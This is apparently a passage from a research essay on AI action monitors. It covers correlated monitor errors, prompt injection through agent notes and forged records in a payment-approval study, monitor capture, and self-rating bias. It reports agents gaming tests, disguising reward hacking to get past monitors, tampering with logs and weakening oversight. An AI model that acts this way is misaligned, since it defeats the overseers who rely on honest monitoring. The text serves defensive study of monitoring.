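To miss fewer faults, a developer can run several monitors on each action and block the action if any of them flags it. How much this helps depends on how often the monitors miss the same faults. Suppose each of three monitors misses 17% of faults, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test. If their errors are independent, together they miss about 0.5% of faults (0.17³), but if they all miss the same faults, together they still miss 17%, as one monitor would.

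Real monitors fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two of them. Write p₁ and p₂ for their miss rates and ρ for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The share of faults that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two monitors each miss 17% of faults and their errors are independent, both would miss the same 2.9% of faults. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.3, that share would rise to 7.1%.

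Extra monitors can also add false alarms. If three monitors each wrongly block 0.4% of sound actions, and never the same ones, together they wrongly block 1.2%. In the worst case, they also miss the same faulty actions, so a developer gets three times the false alarms and hardly any extra protection.

### Programs written separately that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. This works only if the two programs rarely make the same mistake.

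Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program. Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

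Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. They concluded that using several programs may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless.

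In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the faulty programs drew the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

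Voting still helped, because it removes mistakes that only one of the three programs makes. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and any two sound programs can outvote it. Voting doesn't remove mistakes that at least two of the three programs make on the same test, which is why the worst trio still failed on 419 tests.

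### Language models that make the same mistakes

Monitors are more alike than the students were, since many of them run on models trained on similar text. To measure the similarity, researchers have to allow for accuracy, because two good models agree often just by being right. If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently, they agree on 82%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond that level. In its simplest form, their score is:

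(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agreed on 91% of questions, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The tests were multiple-choice and the models are now old, so the trend may not have continued, but it gives some reason to doubt that better models will make more independent mistakes.

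The researchers also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model 67%. A monitor may therefore be too lenient towards an agent that makes similar mistakes, even if another company built the agent. This effect is separate from any leniency a model shows towards its own actions.

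Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. With k judges and an average correlation r between their errors, the panel is worth:

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine together were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes.

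The nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong about 9% of the time. People disagreed about many of these items too, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the items' difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall.

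### What mixing model families cures

An obvious remedy is to choose monitors from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families. They used a probe on each model's internal numbers to read its verdict on a set of claims, then counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim.

With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when the models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

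The formula for two monitors shows how this can happen. If two monitors from one family each miss 17% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, about 8.0% of faults get past both. Replacing one with an equally good monitor from another family, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, reduces that figure to 6.6%. But if the replacement misses 22% of faults, the figure is 7.8%, and almost all the benefit of mixing families is lost.

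Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, a far wider spread than the difference between same-family and mixed pairs. A developer should therefore test the chosen pair on cases like those it will monitor. Accuracy deserves as much attention as variety. When Gorbett and colleagues took verdicts from probes instead of the models' text, shared acceptance of false claims fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text verdicts.

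Measuring shared error normally requires known correct answers, which a developer rarely has for live traffic. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. A developer could similarly ask two monitors whether an action is within the user's permission and, separately, whether it goes beyond it. The check gives only a minimum for shared error, because it can't distinguish two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are correct.

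### Twelve monitors and three records

So far, every model in a panel has judged the same material. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) varied the evidence as well as the model. In the experiment, an agent proposes a payment and attaches a note justifying it. The user's request names the supplier but gives no account number or amount, so a monitor has to find them in one of three sources: the invoice email, the supplier's record in the company's accounting system, or the supplier's web portal.

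There were twelve monitors, one for each combination of four small models (from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families) and three sources. Every monitor received the request, the proposed payment, the agent's note and one source. Some attacks were meant to get a fraudulent payment approved, and others to get a correct one blocked. The attacks forged details in a source or planted misleading text in a source or the agent's note.

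Zanolini fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before running any monitor. The first study, with 2,200 cases, put every group of monitors that an attack had fooled on a single list. Given that list, no approval rule could pass the test set in advance. But the groups fooled into approving a fraud all read the same source, while those fooled into blocking a correct payment were spread over all three sources. Zanolini then registered predictions based on this pattern and tested them on 6,560 new cases.

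In about 0.1% of 3,120 attempted frauds, at least two monitors that read different sources wrongly approved the same payment. The design guarantees part of this result, since a forged invoice can mislead only the monitors that read the invoice. But all twelve monitors also read the agent's note, so a persuasive enough note could have fooled them all into approving a fraud. None of the notes made the model it targeted approve more than 8.3% of the frauds used to develop them.

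Getting monitors to block correct payments was much easier. Of 38 notes written to make one or two model families do this, all made Ministral reject at least half of the correct payments. Seventeen did the same to Qwen, nine to Llama and none to Gemma. The notes often worked on families they weren't written for.

### Why approval followed the source and blocking followed the model

The likely reason is that the two errors require different things of a monitor. Before approving a payment, the monitor has to find that the account and amount match their source. Even with a note stating that they match, it can still compare the figures. If an attacker forges the source, the figures will match and the monitor will approve the payment with apparently good reason. Every other monitor that relies on that source would also approve it, whatever model it runs on.

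A false warning in the agent's note can be enough to make a monitor block a payment even when every figure matches, and it reaches all twelve monitors at once. Whether a monitor blocks the payment depends on how readily its model follows instructions planted in material it was meant only to inspect. When Zanolini hid the note from the monitors, no attack of this kind made any model block more than 6.7% of correct payments.

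The division has exceptions. Small models missed some frauds after reading a false notice, planted in a source, that the supplier had changed its account. A forged source can also make the monitors that read it block a correct payment, because the figures no longer match. Zanolini wrongly predicted that blocking errors would follow the model's family more than the source. Each model's readiness to obey predicted which monitors would block together much better than its family did.

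The monitors were instructed to compare each payment with its source field by field, which may also have helped keep notes from leading them to approve payments. Under an earlier version of the instructions without that step, one Llama monitor approved 6 of 20 ordinary frauds.

Zanolini later gave a sample of the first study's cases to four larger models, without registering predictions. The table shows how all the models responded to misleading notes from the agent.

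| Model | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 8.9 billion parameters | 0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 0% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0% | 15.3% |
| Gemma 4, about 4 billion | 0% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% |

A model's size doesn't predict how well it resists planted instructions. The smallest model did better than the other small ones, and DeepSeek's much larger model did worse than three of the four small models. But forged sources fooled all four larger models. Even a model that ignores every planted instruction cannot detect that a record is false when it has no other record to check it against.

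The notes had been written against the small models, so the zeros are less impressive. When Zanolini had another model write attacks for Opus, none of 640 verdicts changed. A second writing model got Opus to block 11 of 320 correct payments, all of which had the same piece of text in the invoice. That text contained no instruction, but Opus treated it as a sign of tampering. In a follow-up test, Opus rejected 30% of correct payments whose invoices contained the text, while the other three larger models rejected none. Opus's caution is understandable, but a company that required every monitor to approve would have blocked those payments.

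### Counting sources instead of votes

If an attacker forges the invoice, the four monitors that read it may all approve the fraudulent payment, so a rule that counts votes must require at least five approvals to be safe. But that rule would reject a correct payment if a planted note led every monitor except the three running on Gemma to block it, because the payment would get only three approvals.

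Zanolini's alternative approves a payment if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources. The four monitors fooled by the forged invoice read only one source between them, so the fraud fails. The three Gemma monitors read three sources, so the correct payment goes through. The next table compares the rules on attacks that were not used to choose their settings.

| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
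|---|---|---|
| All twelve must approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| At least seven must approve | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| At least five must approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Votes weighted by each monitor's accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The weighted vote, the best of the vote-counting rules, blocked about eight times as many correct payments as the two-source rule at the same level of safety. Most payments in the test were under attack, so the results don't predict how many correct payments either rule would block at an ordinary company. The two-source rule still did better, but by a smaller margin, when the attacks targeted a model family that hadn't been used to set the rules.

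The rule doesn't require an estimate of which models are easily fooled, but it works only if each fraud fools models from only one source. A single mistaken approval from another source lets the fraud through, which is how 0.1% of frauds were approved. Requiring two approvals from outside any one source stopped those frauds but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

With three monitors running on Opus and three on GPT-6 Astra, the two-source rule and several ordinary voting rules all blocked nothing and approved no fraud. Counting sources therefore matters most when an attacker can persuade some, but not all, of the monitors to block.

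### The worst-case test and the rule engine

Zanolini also asked whether any rule could handle every attack in the study. One example of what can go wrong is a pool of three monitors in which one model reads the invoice, another reads the portal, and a rule engine checks the supplier's record. A rule engine is an ordinary program that compares fields such as account numbers. It doesn't read notes, so it can't follow instructions planted in one.

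If a note causes both models to vote against a correct payment, only the engine approves it. If an attacker forges the supplier's record to get a fraudulent payment through, again only the engine approves. The first payment should go through and the second should be blocked, but the votes are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on these votes can get both right.

In general, write A for any group of monitors that one attack can fool into approving a fraud, R for any group that one attack can fool into blocking a correct payment, and M for all the monitors. A rule that always decides correctly exists only if:

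A ∪ R ≠ M for every such A and R

For every pair of attacks, one of each kind, at least one monitor must be fooled by neither. The twelve monitors failed this test. One note, written to target Gemma, caused ten of them to block at least half of the correct payments. The other two, one running on Qwen and one on Gemma, both read the invoice, and a forged invoice could make both approve a fraud. Zanolini reported this as a negative result for the twelve, under the terms set in advance.

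The failure did less practical damage than one might expect. A monitor counted as fooled if it erred on half the payments, so some of the ten monitors still approved many of the payments. When Zanolini simulated an attacker who picked the most effective attack against each rule, the two-source rule blocked 10% of correct payments, the weighted vote blocked 60%, and a simple majority blocked all of them.

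Adding a rule engine that checked the supplier's record restored the condition for every attack in the study. When the note that had fooled ten monitors was used, the two invoice readers and the engine still approved, so the approvals came from two sources, the invoice and the supplier's record. In a simple majority vote, the ten fooled monitors would have outvoted the engine. With the engine included, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote-counting rule. Zanolini had planned this test in advance too.

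Defending against a stronger attacker, who forges one record and misleads every model about the same payment, takes three engines checking three independent records, so that two still approve after the forgery. Zanolini concedes that if all three records were structured data, three engines could do the whole job without language models. The models are useful for reading emails and web pages, and for judging actions that have no fields to compare.

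### A critic needs its own evidence

Suppose an attacker changes the account number on an invoice to one ending in 9902, and the agent proposes to pay that account. A neutral monitor that checks the payment against the invoice finds that the numbers match. Using only the invoice, a critic told to find something wrong with the payment finds the same match, and so would ten such critics. A critic that opens the supplier's record and finds an account ending in 4417 can refute the payment, even if it isn't especially hostile.

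In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics running on the same model as the proposer helped some judges, but those tasks contained everything needed to check the answer. Giving the model an opposing role doesn't correct its misconceptions about the subject, or the error in a false document when no other document is available. In Kohli's panel, rewording the instructions left the number of effective votes between about 2.0 and 2.5. However, the reworded instructions still asked for the same classification, which is a weaker change than assigning an opponent.

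An opponent may even be easier to manipulate into blocking, because planted notes worked mainly by giving monitors a reason to block, and an opponent is already looking for one. These studies didn't test this, but a developer should measure it before giving an opponent's objections much weight.

A developer with a limited budget does better to give monitors different evidence before adding another model or another role. In the payment study, a shared source predicted well whether two monitors would fail together, while a shared model family predicted it hardly at all. The critic should fetch its own evidence, because an agent that chooses what the critic reads can pass on its own mistake. Two documents count as one source if the same database feeds both.

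### Actions with no independent record

Zanolini expects the results to carry over to refunds, purchases, changes of address or bank details, and grants of access to a computer system. In each case, a company can keep records that the person making the request doesn't control. Nobody has yet tested those cases.

Monitors can't check other actions, such as writing a contract clause, against a record like an account number. Whether an email to a customer is tactful is a matter of judgement, so two sound monitors may disagree. A monitor can check a change to a program against tests and a specification, but if the specification is wrong or ambiguous, the problem affects every monitor that relies on it.

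A request can also be wrong from the start. If a criminal takes over an employee's account and orders a payment to a real supplier, the payment may match the invoice, the supplier's record and the portal even though it shouldn't be made. Zanolini leaves this case to other safeguards, such as confirming who made the request or requiring a second person to approve it.

There is usually only one record of what a user meant. In the branch case, every monitor must infer the user's wishes from the same four words, "clean up old branches". If those words mislead one monitor, they will probably mislead the others too.

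## How a monitor comes to side with the agent or its maker

A monitor can have all the facts it needs and still favour the agent. Economists call the equivalent problem in government "regulatory capture", where a regulator that should protect the public ends up serving the industry it regulates. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Capture can happen without bribery, because an agency that depends on companies for information, and whose staff hope to work for them later, can come to share their view of what is reasonable.

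A monitor is captured when its judgement comes to follow the agent, or the agent's maker, instead of the people it should protect. Suppose an agent proposes a payment to an account that doesn't match the supplier's record. A monitor that misreads a digit and approves the payment has simply made an error. It is captured if it notices the mismatch but accepts the agent's unsupported claim that the supplier has changed banks. It is colluding if it recognises the payment as fraud and approves it to help the agent.

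A developer can separate capture from plain error by keeping the action the same and changing only something that shouldn't matter, such as a reassuring explanation that adds no evidence. Write s(a, neutral) for the monitor's suspicion of action a without the explanation and s(a, favourable) for its suspicion with it. Then:

shift = average of [s(a, neutral) − s(a, favourable)]

A monitor that errs at random has a shift near zero, however inaccurate it is. A positive shift means the agent's account makes the monitor more lenient. Collusion could also produce a positive shift, so we can't tell from the shift alone whether the leniency was deliberate.

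### Persuasion by the agent

Auto mode withholds the agent's messages from its monitor so that the agent can't talk the monitor into a bad decision. In Anthropic's examples, an agent might write that the user implicitly approved the action earlier or that the target definitely belongs to the agent. An overeager agent may believe such claims because it has misjudged what it is permitted to do, and the monitor could then make the same mistake.

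When Anthropic also gave the monitor the agent's messages and the tool results, the monitor did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic doesn't report scores for this comparison. It suggests that a longer transcript is harder to read and leaves more room for the agent's framing to influence the monitor. Only the second explanation would mean the monitor was siding with the agent, and the result can't distinguish between the two.

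OpenAI made a different choice for Auto-review.

| Material | Auto mode's monitor | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes, except simple look-ups | Yes, the relevant ones |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Tool results | Generally no | Yes, the relevant ones |
| Agent's private reasoning | No | No |

Withholding tool results protects the monitor from instructions planted in them, but it hides where the agent got its facts. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, Auto mode's monitor can't check whether the agent found that name in a list of jobs or made it up. Auto-review can check the list, but it also reads everything else the tool returned and what the agent wrote about it. The two companies tested their monitors on different actions, so their results don't show which choice is better.

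Software could supply some of the missing facts without passing on any prose. Claude Code already does this when it runs `git status` before a command that would discard unsaved changes. It could also report that "abc123" appeared in the output of an earlier command and that a colleague started the job. If the agent cited a particular user message as its authorisation, the software could fetch the original so that the monitor could read it without the agent's interpretation.

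A monitor that doesn't read the agent's reasoning also misses any admissions in it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models often state in their reasoning that they are cheating, or that they are transferring money because a website told them to. Judging actions alone has also become less reliable. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), described in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

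Anthropic regards monitoring a model's reasoning and monitoring its actions as complementary. A model that hides its motives may still propose an action that breaks a rule, while its reasoning may reveal the motives behind an action that looks harmless. If a separate monitor reads the reasoning, a developer can get both kinds of evidence without exposing the action monitor to persuasion. Either monitor could then stop an action, and the other could not overrule it.

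### A model that rates its own work

A model may also be lenient because it produced the action itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by having ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions in three arrangements. In the first, a user presented the action in a new conversation. In the second, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in the same reply.

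In one experiment, models wrote patches for real bugs in open-source software and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The software's own tests then showed which patches worked. When a model rated its patch in a new conversation, the AUC was 0.99, meaning that it ranked about 1% of pairs of good and bad patches wrongly. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89, or about 11% of pairs ranked wrongly, when it did so in the same turn. These figures are not averages over the ten models.

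The change raised the ratings of bad patches most, bringing them closer to the ratings of good ones. Any threshold now misses more bad patches or rejects more good ones. If the model had instead added one point to every rating, the AUC would have stayed at 0.99 and a developer could have corrected the bias by raising the threshold by one point.

The effect was sometimes extreme. In one experiment, it made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that carried out a planted instruction. In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Reversals in the other direction were a fifth to a tenth as common.

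Telling a model who wrote a patch barely changed its ratings. Its average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the instructions named the model itself, another model or no author. The bias was also much weaker, and often absent, when the earlier reply contained another model's work. The AUC remained 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5 in the same two follow-up arrangements. Khullar and colleagues don't know what causes the bias, but it seems to depend on the model having generated the action in the same conversation. Letting the model reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias.

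This pattern is some evidence against deliberate collusion. A model that wanted to protect its own work would presumably also do so when told the work was its own, although it might not believe this. Khullar and colleagues conclude that failures that look like collusion can happen without a secret plan.

Developers can avoid this bias by copying the action and the relevant transcript into a new conversation and asking for the rating there. They may be tempted to ask a follow-up question in the original conversation instead, because it is simpler and lets the model reuse computation. Auto mode and Auto-review both run the reviewer separately from the agent, which should avoid this form of the bias. Even in a new conversation, a monitor can still be lenient towards an agent that makes similar mistakes to its own. Goel and colleagues found this leniency even between models from different companies.

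A developer can easily overlook the problem in testing, because many tests use a fixed set of actions that other models or people produced. On those actions, asking for a judgment in a follow-up question can work as well as asking in a new conversation. The developer may then choose a threshold that misses far more faults once the monitor is judging its own model's actions. The tests should therefore include actions that the model has just taken, presented exactly as they will be in the product. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in a long working session is still unknown.

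### Training an agent to pass

A developer can use a monitor to train an agent by taking away reward whenever the monitor flags a fault. The agent can avoid this penalty by behaving well or by committing faults that the monitor doesn't recognise. *hacktrace* (2026), which covers monitors for cheating in code, describes this as a feedback loop in which training changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect.

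In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that cheated on their tasks and often said so in their reasoning. According to the summary of that work in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), penalising a model when a monitor found cheating in its reasoning could fail to stop the cheating and could lead the model to obscure its reasoning instead.

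Wong and colleagues found similar evasion in a small Qwen model that doesn't write out its reasoning. They trained it on programming problems with a loophole: the model could replace the function that ran the tests, so that any answer passed. One monitor was a much larger Qwen model instructed to look for cheating, and another was a probe that read the small model's internal activations. Most training runs still ended with the model cheating, even though training penalised the cheating that the monitors detected.

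The small model made its cheating look legitimate to get past the larger model monitoring it. The share of cheating answers with a block of explanation after the code was 5% without the monitor and 29% with it. The share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. Nobody told the model to persuade the monitor, but training rewarded answers that got past it, and explanations helped some of them do so.

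The probe failed at first because the model used cheats that the probe had missed from the start. Later, the model's activations shifted so that cheating produced a lower score. A probe can't be persuaded by arguments because it doesn't read them, but training can still lead a model to exploit the probe's weaknesses.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work during training. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that were given the right answer but gave the wrong verdict at random. One that was right only 70% of the time prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or greater accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. The researchers estimated that with a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. But a model that finds a disguise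 the monitor always misses can get the 3 points for passing the tests every time.

Stronger penalties didn't solve the problem. Interventions suppressed more cheating when they gave the model more information about what the monitor would flag, but models also evaded these interventions more often. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, while letting a judge reason had mixed effects. All these results come from one small model, so they show how evasion can develop but not how common it is in commercial agents.

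A monitor's verdicts can come to favour the agent even if the monitor's own judgement stays the same, because the agent has adapted to its weaknesses. The main remedy is to check the finished agent with a monitor that played no part in its training. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses one judge in training and three other monitors to evaluate the result.

Trębacz and colleagues also recommend separate checks for training and deployment. Codex's code writer and code reviewer are the same model given different tasks, so the team watches for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks. They acknowledge that there is no clean way to measure this directly. Developers act on the reviewer's comments at similar rates whether a human or Codex wrote the code, which is indirect evidence that the model hasn't learned to do this so far.

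A second monitor helps only if it has different weaknesses, and monitors from different companies often make the same errors. The developer must also keep the second monitor from influencing training indirectly. Korbak and colleagues warn that repeatedly using a monitor to find and close loopholes in training tasks may favour models whose reasoning reveals less. Choosing the version of an agent that receives the fewest flags could have a similar effect, since its faults may just be the hardest to detect.

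### The maker's interest in a lenient monitor

The company that makes an agent often makes its monitor too, and chooses the threshold. A false alarm interrupts a customer straight away, but a missed fault may go unnoticed for months or forever. In the earlier calculation for auto mode, 10,000 actions produced about 40 false alarms and 2 missed faults. Customers could complain about all 40 false alarms, but only about the missed faults they discovered. If the company adjusts the threshold in response to complaints, most adjustments will make the monitor more lenient, even if everyone at the company wants it to be safe.

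This argument is based on incentives, and showing that such drift occurs would take records of a monitor's error rates over several years. There are also pressures in the other direction, such as the bad publicity when an agent deletes a customer database. Anthropic made the thresholds of its content filters for Fable 5 stricter, and it strengthened auto mode after Apollo Research got past it. Even a deliberate choice to accept more missed faults, as OpenAI made for its code reviewer, isn't necessarily capture, because people switch off a monitor that interrupts them too often.

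The conflict is sharper when a company monitors agents it uses internally. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors are now the main oversight of such agents, and that developers often build the monitors from their own internal models. So the same company makes the agent, uses it, checks it and decides whether to disclose a failure.

### Auditors paid by the factories they inspected

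Economists have tested what happens when a checker's income no longer depends on the business it checks. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how this rewarded auditors for leniency, because factories could choose auditors known for favourable reports, and those auditors could expect more work.

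Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped measurements and wrote down acceptable figures. On paper, an auditor could already lose its licence for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

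The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories. The researchers assigned about half of them, at random, to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could no longer choose one.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
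4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In 29% of readings under the old system, auditors falsely reported that the factory met the pollution standard, often by placing the figure just below the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

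Emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories. The regulator punished extreme violations most severely, so those factories had the most to fear from accurate reports.

The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Re-checks alone would leave an auditor with a reason to be lenient, because factories could still choose whom to rehire. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that in 2015 the regulator issued new guidelines requiring random assignment.

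### From factories to agents

The comparison applies best to the people who build and tune a monitor, because a language model itself has no licence or repeat business to lose. The company behind it may gain from a reputation for few interruptions, much as an auditor in Gujarat gained from a reputation for lenient reports. The comparison is even closer if an agent's maker buys its monitor from another company, because that company wants to keep its contract.

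Pollution mostly harmed people outside the factory, so the factory had little reason to want an honest auditor. A coding agent's user, by contrast, may lose their own files if the monitor misses a fault, so they have a reason to choose a stricter product. That reason is weaker when the damage is hard to notice or falls on somebody else, such as a colleague whose branch the agent deletes.

The engineers in Gujarat could also check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. A monitor's verdict about what a user meant is harder to check, because two careful reviewers may disagree. Independence matters less when a machine can settle the question. Nicholas Ryan, one of the researchers, told Quartz that the advice about hiring auditors is probably less relevant in the United States, where automated equipment often measures emissions (*India cut pollution by not letting the polluters pay to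 be audited*). Independence also matters less for a program that compares two account numbers, provided nobody has tampered with the program or the records.

Finally, Gujarat had a regulator that could close a factory or cut off its electricity. More accurate reports about an agent would change little if nobody had the power to act on them. The study supports giving monitors independent checks and removing rewards for leniency, but its 80% figure should not be used to predict results for AI.

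### Testing the monitor itself

A developer can test a monitor by planting actions known to be wrong among ordinary ones, with the planted commands disabled so that they do no damage. Anthropic tested human approvers this way. Duflo and colleagues mention an economic counterpart from a theoretical paper by Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes the conditions and checks whether the inspector reports the change.

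Testers can use planted faults to measure capture as well as accuracy. They show the monitor each fault twice, once alone and once with a confident but empty explanation from the agent, and measure how much the monitor's suspicion changes. To measure the effect of authorship, they compare the monitor's ratings in a new conversation with its ratings in the conversation where the agent acted. To detect the effects of training, they compare the monitor used in training with one that was not. If the first monitor flags fewer faults in each successive version of the agent while the second keeps finding them, the agent has probably learned to get past the first.

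Someone other than the maker should choose the planted faults, because it is easy to pick ones the monitor will catch. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

Random re-checks of real approvals can find faults that nobody thought to plant. The number needed depends on how common missed faults are. Write e for the share of approved actions that are faulty and n for the number re-checked. If the re-check recognises every fault, the chance of finding at least one is:

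1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

In Gujarat, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance, so re-checking ten readings at random would have had about a 97% chance of finding a false one. If an action monitor lets through 2 faults in every 10,000 approvals, it takes about 15,000 random re-checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. If 1% of approved deletions on shared servers were faulty, about 300 re-checks of those deletions would give a 95% chance, so it makes sense to sample irreversible actions more heavily.

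Letting an outsider control the threshold would address the maker's interest more directly. A customer, insurer or regulator could cap the miss rate for irreversible actions and leave the maker free to reduce false alarms within that limit. The outsider could also keep a secret set of actions and test the monitor on it after every update. If the miss rate rose as the false-alarm rate fell, the update probably made the monitor more lenient.

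monika_j and Hobbhahn propose independent evaluators who work inside the developer. They would test claims such as that monitors cover every internal use of agents, that the monitors would detect an agent operating without permission, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Evaluators inside the company can examine systems that outsiders can't, but the experience in Gujarat suggests also asking who selects them, who pays them and whether the developer can end their contract after a bad report.

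None of these tests helps if the agent can alter the monitor or its records. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Auto mode's block rules prohibit an agent from changing its own permissions or disabling logging, but they work only if the monitor recognises what a command will do. It is safer to keep the monitor's settings and logs under a separate account, where the agent's tools can't change them. The computer's ordinary access controls will then block any change the agent attempts, whatever reason it gives.

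### Does an opponent resist capture better?

An opponent is likely to resist persuasion because its task is to find what is wrong with the agent's account, so a reassuring explanation gives it another claim to check. An opponent that must state its objections also leaves a record. If the judge repeatedly overrules well-supported objections, an auditor can read them and ask why. By contrast, outsiders may not notice when a company makes a neutral monitor more lenient by raising a threshold from 0.7 to 0.8.

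A critic that runs on the same model as the agent can still find faults, as experiments by Elasky and colleagues showed. But those critics were free to agree, so the result is stronger evidence for having a separate critic than for forcing a critic to object.

Other evidence suggests that the role offers limited protection. The judge in Wong and colleagues' coding experiment was told to look for cheating, yet training still produced explanations that got past it. In Khullar and colleagues' study, instructions such as "judge this fairly" had little effect in a new conversation, while moving the action into the model's own earlier reply had a large effect. The study didn't test an instruction to attack the action, so a monitor given that instruction might do better, but a developer shouldn't assume that a role will cancel the bias.

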